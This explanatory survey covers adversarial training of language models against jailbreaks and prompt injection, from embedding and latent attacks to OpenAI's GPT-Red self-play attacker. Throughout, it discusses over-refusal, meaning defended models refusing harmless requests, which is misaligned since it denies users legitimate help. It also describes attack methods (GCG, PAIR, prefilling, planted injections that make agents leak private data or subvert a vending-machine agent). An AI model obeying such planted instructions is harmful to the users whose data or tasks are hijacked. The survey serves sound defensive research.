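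Their training method, R2D2, saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attacked prompts. Before each weight update, it takes eight of them and improves each with five more GCG steps from where the last ones stopped, much as "free" adversarial training reuses its last perturbation. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. For an attacked prompt x′, the loss is

> −log p(refusal | x′) − log(1 − p(harmful answer | x′)) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

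The first term moves the model toward a fixed refusal, and the second moves it away from the answer the attacker wants. The third preserves ordinary ability, because without it a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

Training Mistral 7B this way took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had only standard safety training. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request.

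### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the search over tokens with gradient steps on the embeddings. Their method, CAT, adds a perturbation to every token's embedding. For most of their seven-billion-parameter models, they limited its ℓ2 norm to 5% of the average embedding's length. Ten steps find the perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the developer then minimises

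> log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

This is not quite the min-max objective used for images, because the attack maximises only the first term. The away term is log p, where p is the probability of the harmful answer, while R2D2 uses −log(1 − p). Once p is 0.1%, R2D2's term is only 0.001, so lowering p further barely reduces the loss, whereas log p keeps falling. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's version gave a much worse balance between safety and usefulness. But log p has no lower limit and can dominate training until the model refuses ordinary requests, so they give almost no reward for lowering it below a cut-off, usually −5. A second method, CAPO, compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model and needs no ordinary training data.

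| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward and backward passes per attacked prompt | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 166 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |
| Seconds per weight update | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Xhonneux and colleagues put the saving at 299 times or more, which is the ratio for CAPO. The same totals give a ratio of 708 for CAT. Both ratios assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each. *HarmBench* describes 500 updates with eight prompts each, which would take about 10 million passes, or 44 times CAT's total. The saving is large under either set of assumptions, and it explains why most later work uses continuous attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same reason.

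The table shows how CAT changed the success rates of two attacks on 40 harmful requests, and the share of 40 harmless requests that the models answered.

| Model | GCG, before and after | PAIR, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
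| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

Training on perturbed embeddings therefore protected every model against a search over real tokens, although most perturbed embeddings match no real text. It protected them much less against PAIR, whose rewritten prompts can be far from the original request.

A control run shows that the attacks used in training matter. For Gemma, CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by 52.5 points, from 70% to 17.5%, while the same fine-tuning without attacks lowered it by only 2.5 points, or one request. Training with a single attack step lowered it by 62.5 points, so one step may be enough, but the team tested that version only against GCG.

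### Perturbing the model's activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the perturbation deeper into the network. Suppose f computes the activations of some inner layer, the numbers it passes on to the next layer, and g computes the output from them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) minimises

> the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

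Inner layers represent text more abstractly than embeddings do, so one perturbation there might stand for many different prompts, including ones the developer has not thought of. However, some perturbed activations correspond to no possible prompt. In tests on backdoors and unfamiliar attacks, latent adversarial training (LAT) usually did better than perturbing the input or the embeddings, but it was less predictable and its results depended on the choice of layer. On one of two datasets used with Llama 2, training against perturbed embeddings removed backdoors better than LAT did.

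The perturbations in this first version only pushed the model away from the correct output. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used perturbations that pushed the model toward a specific harmful answer, and applied them to four layers as well as to the embeddings. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. Refusal training uses the toward and away terms without any attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

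| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Training took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The difference in GPU hours was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many. Perturbations without a target gave similar protection against some attacks but much less against prefilling and GCG.

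These success rates depend heavily on the program that judges the answers. With the judge from *HarmBench*, PAIR succeeded against the original model in 54.0% of cases instead of 8.9%. The ranking of the methods stayed about the same.

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that training against latent attacks would remove harmful abilities rather than hide them, but their tests only partly supported this. They made models forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten text. The retraining restored on average 75% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 60% after unlearning with latent attacks.

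### Combining rewritten prompts with embedding attacks

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) addressed the weakness against rewritten prompts. It first rewrites a harmful request in a persuasive style, which takes little computation, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version, so the search starts from a prompt that is already a jailbreak. The table shows results for Zephyr 7B. Under "Any attack", a request counts as broken if at least one of the tested attacks succeeds. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

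| Training | Persuasive rewriting | GCG | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewritten prompts only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewritten prompts or embedding attacks | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
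| MixAT with GCG | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely and CAT nearly did, but both left the model vulnerable to rewritten prompts, while training on rewritten prompts left it vulnerable to GCG. Most of the improvement comes from combining the two kinds of training. Applying them to the same prompt lowered the combined success rate from 22.5% to 15% and preserved far more harmless answers. Adding GCG attacks to the training halved that rate but took eight times the computation.

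### Distributional adversarial training

MixAT's protection did not extend to every kind of rewritten prompt. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, divide the remaining error into two parts. First, the attack may be too weak to find the worst perturbation of a given training prompt. Second, the harmful prompts in the training set may cover only a small part of what people might write, so translating a request or putting it in the past tense can be enough to move it outside what the set covers. Embedding attacks reduce only the first error.

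Hu and colleagues widened the training set by generating prompts to fit harmful answers. An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt, but a diffusion language model learns prompts and answers jointly, so it can also fill in a prompt that fits a given answer. For each of 100 kinds of harmful request in the training part of *HarmBench*, they used the diffusion model LLaDA-8B to generate 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the target model.

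They then ran continuous adversarial training on these 1,600 prompts, a combination they call distributional adversarial training (DAT). The attack took 20 steps for one model and 40 for the other, with practically no limit on the perturbation's size. They replaced the usual loss term for preserving ordinary ability with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and trained models' predictions on ordinary prompts.

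A theorem supports the approach. If the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, its average over generated prompts differs from its average over real prompts by at most 2Mτ, where τ is the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions for a given answer, averaged over answers. Nobody can measure τ for natural language, and keeping only the most effective prompts changes their distribution, so the bound helps explain the approach but doesn't guarantee that it works.

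The table gives attack success rates on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The "random changes" attack makes 1,000 copies of a request with scrambled words and altered characters. The "unaltered" attack samples 1,000 answers to the original request, and the "filled-in" attack uses prompts from a diffusion model. Circuit breakers are a related defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content.

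| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Unaltered | Filled-in | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
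| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

The combined attacks succeeded by far the least often against DAT, but its lead over MixAT comes entirely from the filled-in prompts. On Llama, the other four attacks together succeeded on at most 10% of requests after MixAT and at least 8% after DAT. DAT had also trained on filled-in prompts, though for requests from a different benchmark, and the other methods had not. The result still shows a weakness in those methods, since an attacker can use a diffusion model too, but it is weaker evidence of how DAT would do against an unfamiliar attack.

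In the row for generated prompts alone, random changes to the text succeeded 88% of the time, so embedding attacks are still necessary. Increasing the number of generated prompts per kind of request from one to 16 cut the success rate of filled-in prompts from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts also mattered, since training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 gave about half as much robustness as training on the 16 most effective, with compliance held equal.

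DAT barely changed Llama's general knowledge scores. It lowered Qwen's score on MMLU from 78.9% to 77.3% and on an easy science test from 86.2% to 81.6%.

### Latent attacks without a target

CAT, LAT and DAT aim their perturbations at prepared harmful answers, which tend to be similar. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead search for 64 directions at once without specifying any answer. They add each direction to the activations at layer 10 and measure the average shift in the activations at layer 20 over eight harmful prompts. The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the attack maximises C's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

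The nuclear norm grows when the shifts get longer and when they point in different directions. For two shifts of length 1, it is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Different directions led a model to comply in different ways, for example through role play, code or another language. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

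The table gives the average harmfulness score (0 to 100) over seven attacks, then the share of harmless borderline requests in OR-Bench that the model refused. ReFAT and Deep-Refusal train against the removal of a model's internal signal for refusal.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.4; 5.6% | 15.7; 10.0% | 50.8; 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2; 21.5% | 6.6; 38.4% | 12.7; 4.7% |
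| ReFAT | 8.9; 16.7% | 7.2; 29.9% | 12.1; 3.6% |
| Deep-Refusal | 9.0; 18.1% | 6.7; 32.3% | 11.9; 3.9% |
| DAT | 8.7; 15.4% | 6.3; 27.4% | 10.9; 3.3% |
| Target-free | 4.1; 12.5% | 4.2; 19.5% | 5.3; 4.2% |

On Llama, nearly three-quarters of the lead over DAT comes from a single attack, which hides the request in computer code. The seven attacks also don't include filled-in prompts, against which DAT has its main advantage, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more robust overall.

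Targeted LAT takes 20 passes per direction. Finding 64 directions together takes ten forward and ten backward passes in total, or 0.31 per direction, but needs roughly 64 times as much activation memory.

### Random noise in place of the attack

Few researchers have trained language models on random perturbations as a control for adversarial ones. Miyato and colleagues found in 2016 that random noise in the embeddings improved a text classifier less than adversarial perturbations did. Casper and colleagues ran the same control on activations, using random perturbations with the same norm as the adversarial ones. On images, latent adversarial training (LAT) gave the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy throughout. On text classification its advantage was small, and random noise sometimes did as well or better. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 to remove backdoors, every method, including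 random noise, made the backdoors stronger in some runs. None of these experiments tested jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues found that only 17% of answers produced with random directions passed their threshold for harm, compared with 72% after two steps of optimisation. Training a model to refuse under random directions would therefore mostly use cases it already refuses. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar problem with random noise on images.

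NEFTune (2023), the best-known use of noise in embeddings, adds uniform noise while a model is fine-tuned on instructions and sample answers, to stop it from copying the samples' wording too closely. On one dataset, the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's rose from about 30% to 65%. NEFTune's developers measured the quality of answers, not resistance to jailbreaks. A large effect on robustness is unlikely for the same reason as with images. A prompt of 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has 81,920 coordinates, so if the loss is roughly linear, an attacker's perturbation changes it about 286 times as much as random noise of the same length typically does.

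However, random noise can be a strong attack on text because the attacker needs only one success. If each altered copy of a request has a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who tries 1,000 copies has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. In tests by Hu and colleagues, random changes broke the original Llama on 99% of requests and the CAT-trained version on none. Training on embedding attacks thus also protected the model against random changes, much as PGD training does for image classifiers.

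### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests, is the counterpart of lost clean accuracy in image classifiers. The model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the 40 harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. It had partly learned to recognise the grammar of its training data instead of harmful content. It refused a plain command to tell a story but agreed when asked politely, and polite wording could also get it to answer a harmful request.

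Standard tests of ability can miss refusals of harmless questions. Developers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message, and a model that has learned to refuse in conversation may answer normally without it. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 questions and the CAT-trained Zephyr refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none.

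Later methods reduced over-refusal but did not remove it. After DAT, Qwen answered 46.4% of XSTest requests, down from 74.8%. The target-free method doubled the refusal rate on borderline requests for Llama and more than tripled it for Mistral, although its training data included 1,000 other prompts from the same benchmark. Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Dékány and colleagues reported that the original Llama 3 8B answered 98.0% of XSTest requests, while Hu and colleagues reported 66.0%. This gap is larger than many of the differences between defences.

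## From 2025: language models trained against an attacker model

A model trained on perturbed embeddings can still fail when someone rewords a request completely. In the programmes that developers built from 2025 on, a second language model takes over the search for attacks. It writes them in plain text and earns a reward when they succeed. Let φ be the attacker's parameters and θ those of the defender, the model under attack. The two models have separate objectives:

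> attacker: maximise over φ [ the average over scenarios s and attacks a ~ p_φ(a | s) of R_attack(s, a, θ) ]
>
> defender: maximise over θ [ the average over the same s and a of R_defend(s, a, θ) ]

Rusak and colleagues had trained a noise generator for images with a similar objective, but the generator did not receive the image as input. A language-model attacker receives the scenario before writing, so it can fit its text to that scenario.

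Both models are trained with reinforcement learning. Each model generates many responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works even though tokens are discrete, because training the attacker requires only a score for each finished text, not a gradient through it.

Most of this work defends against prompt injection, which became a practical concern when language models began to read email, browse the web and run programs for users. An indirect injection is an instruction planted in outside material, such as a web page. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, which are supposed to take priority.

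### Attacks written by people

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, had relied mainly on people to write the attacks. Their system continued short stories and was meant never to describe a character being injured. One language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any sentence that seemed to describe an injury. An attack succeeded if the classifier accepted a sentence that did describe one. No program could check this reliably, so contractors wrote the attacks and labelled the results.

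The researchers added adversarial examples to the training data in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, GPT-3 produced 12,514 paraphrases of such examples, and contractors made another 4,904 with a tool that suggested word changes. Each time, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples, so the results can't be due to a larger training set.

After all three rounds, contractors needed an average of 44 minutes to find a successful attack by hand, up from 20. With the tool they needed 26 minutes, up from 13. Performance on ordinary stories did not change. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious sentences and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones.

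Adversarial training doubled the attacker's work but did not remove the failures. The contractors' times are also a poor guide to what a more skilled attacker could do, since the researchers found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the attacker, but gave up for two reasons. First, the attacker needed a reward for fooling the classifier, and a judge good enough to give that reward would itself have been a better classifier. They instead rewarded the attacker when two classifiers disagreed, but this often produced harmless sentences that one classifier had wrongly rejected. Second, the attacker's output became repetitive.

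### Fine-tuning Gemini on successful injections

Prompt injection makes the reward easier to define, because a program can often check whether an attack caused the intended action. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, counted an attack on Google's Gemini as successful if the model called a particular function and passed it the user's private data. The attacker controlled an item that Gemini would retrieve but did not know the private data in advance, so a single text had to work across many conversations.

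The Google DeepMind team used several automated methods to produce thousands of successful attacks and planted them in varied conversations. To get correct responses, they added a warning to the prompt and kept only responses in which Gemini ignored the injection and did the user's task. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also trained it by reinforcement learning. The training examples included an email function but not a calendar function, which the team kept for testing.

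The table gives success rates for new attacks that the team optimised against each model. TAP and Actor-Critic produce ordinary language, while Beam Search produces random-looking strings.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
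| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average over the six tests fell from 89% to 42%. Nearly all the protection against random-looking strings carried over to the calendar function, but hardly any of the protection against TAP did. The two models also differ in many ways besides this training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack in ordinary language, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted instructions better.

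An older kind of test, using attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, would not have revealed the weakness. On 1,799 prompts containing these attacks, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used functions that were not in the training data.

Against TAP on the calendar function, a warning in the prompt helped far more than the training, cutting the attack's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. However, the warning told the model not to reveal private information, which a user may sometimes want it to share.

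### A trained attacker for the Atlas browser

Gemini's fine-tuning examples came from a dataset prepared in advance. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that improves through reinforcement learning. The attacker targeted the agent in Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user.

This attacker can test drafts of an attack in a simulator before submitting it. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise its draft. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over theirs. The attacker learned to divert the agent into harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

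OpenAI trained the agent on these attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and announced in December 2025 that all Atlas users had the new version. It published no robustness figures with the update. The company compared prompt injection to online scams and thought that nobody would probably ever solve the problem fully.

### Self-play in GPT-Red

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a much larger version of this programme at OpenAI. They trained an attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play, in which the attacker and its defenders learn at the same time by competing with each other. One round goes as follows:

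1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version.
3. Automated checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
5. Both models get their rewards, and training updates both.

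In indirect scenarios, the attacker gets a reward if a valid attack achieves the goal, and the defender gets one if it ignores the injection and completes the user's task. A defender that stops working on the task gets no reward, which discourages the over-refusal that embedding-based training often caused. In direct scenarios, a program usually checks whether the defender broke one of the developer's rules. For jailbreaks, a grader scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it.

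Wallace and colleagues built most scenarios from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, including web searches, email and calendar work, programming, and operating a computer through screenshots. Each scenario has a threat model, which typically lets the attacker alter one tool response or a few unimportant files, but not the tools themselves or files that carry the user's instructions. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the item it will alter. It can query the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes sees the defender's full record and token probabilities. This access is closer to grey-box than black-box.

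GPT-Red started from the parameters of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model, and Wallace and colleagues call this the largest safety training run ever documented. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

### Many defenders instead of one

Wallace and colleagues name two close predecessors that used self-play between attackers and defenders, *Evolving diverse red-team language models in multi-round multi-agent games* (2023) and *Chasing moving targets with online self-play reinforcement learning for safer language models* (2025), and say their own contribution is mainly scale. *DuoGuard* (2025) also uses two players, but its defender is a classifier that screens text, not a general language model.

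In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, a repetitiveness that Ziegler and colleagues had also encountered. Training against a group of defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to probe each one and adapt. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, so the attacker had learned more than a single attack that worked on every defender.

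Smaller experiments on direct injection support training both the attacker and the defender. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests. When only the attacker learned, it became better at breaking the model it trained against but worse at breaking other models.

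### How strong the attacker is

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper.

Part of this lead comes from testing drafts on the defender. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

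In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 tried to make a programming agent leak data in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut an item's price to 50 cents, order an expensive item to sell at that price and cancel another customer's order.

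### Training GPT-5.6

Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol (the largest), Terra and Luna. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for the models before GPT-5.6.

OpenAI reports that Sol failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections as its best production model of four months earlier, which it does not name. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of one class of direct attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

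Indirect injections succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's success rate was 3.77% against Sol (the largest model), 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines these rates as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defender, which makes them lower than the share of scenarios broken. If an attacker broke every scenario, but only on its hundredth query, the rate would be 1%. The 3.77% for Sol is therefore not comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a percentage of scenarios.

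Even a 0.05% success rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one success. In practice, failures probably cluster in certain scenarios, so some scenarios would be much easier to break than this estimate and others much harder.

### Comparison with PGD training

The table compares this programme with the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

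| | PGD training | Training with GPT-Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker may change | Every pixel value, by up to 8/255 | Usually one message, tool response or small set of files |
| What the attacker knows | The whole network | Part of the scenario and the defender's responses |
| How the attacker searches | Seven gradient steps from a random start | A trained model drafts, tests and revises |
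| Target of the training attacks | The current network | Current defenders in self-play; GPT-5.6 trains on attacks from the finished GPT-Red |
| Main test of the result | PGD with more steps | GPT-Red |

Whereas the budget for images limits the size of a change, the threat model for text limits where the attacker can write, and allows almost any text there that passes the checks. For injections, the correct behaviour stays the same however long or strange the text is, because outside material has no authority to give instructions. But there is no distance within which anyone could prove the model safe, so these programmes have no counterpart to a certified radius.

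PGD runs from different starting points reach similar losses, which is evidence that they come close to the worst case. It is much less clear how close GPT-Red comes. Its success rate kept rising as it made more queries, so a short search misses some attacks. GPT-Red also applies what it learned in earlier scenarios to new ones, so it can learn complex strategies that a fresh search would probably miss. But any strategy it has never discovered is missing from both the training and the test.

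The last stage of training also differs from PGD in that the attacker was fixed. GPT-Red and its self-play defenders adapt to each other, but GPT-Red had finished its own training when it wrote the attacks used to train GPT-5.6. This last stage resembles ensemble adversarial training, which also used attacks from fixed networks and did not protect against attackers who could see the defended network.

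In both programmes, the main attacker used for testing is also the one used for training. Language models have no outside test as standard as AutoAttack is for image classifiers, so evidence of how they handle new attackers comes from held-out data and outside evaluations.

### Whether the gains carry over to new attackers

Held-out tests of GPT-5.6 gave some encouraging results. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each type of task and left programming agents out of the injection training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out test, and 89% in the best case. The attacks were chosen because they had worked before, so the failure rates overstate the risk from a typical attack, but they are still far higher than the headline figure of 0.05%.

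GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack written by people for the 2025 competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. But those attacks were aimed at older models, and the people who wrote them had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. That can matter a lot. Against Gemini 2.5, old attacks succeeded 18% of the time and new ones up to 94.6%. Wallace and colleagues cite *The attacker moves second* (2025), which reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. They attribute this to small collections of training attacks, which a model can learn to recognise without becoming robust in general.

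Training against one type of attack may do little against another. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its gains on prompt injection, did about as well as GPT-5.5 against multi-turn jailbreak attempts. GPT-Red's training included fewer jailbreaks and fewer multi-turn conversations, so this result does not show that the method fails against such attacks.

The next model did improve on jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted multi-turn attackers better than earlier models did. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training, and they differed considerably from the ones it trained against. Astra's training also included other new robustness techniques, so the gain may not come from the attacker model alone.

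The same system card includes a test by Gray Swan, an outside company that evaluates AI systems against attacks. Gray Swan used 1,810 indirect injections from its competitions in early 2026. The table compares the results with those from OpenAI's tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Red, direct, share of queries that succeeded | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect, share of queries that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
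| Gray Swan, indirect, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Both sets of indirect tests show an improvement, but GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of 18 and Gray Swan's by a factor of three. The tests used different measures, and Astra ran with safeguards enabled in Gray Swan's. Still, if part of the robustness were specific to OpenAI's own attacker, one would expect this much larger gain against it. The Gray Swan attacks also predate Astra's release, so an attacker who could adapt to Astra would probably achieve a success rate above 8.5%.
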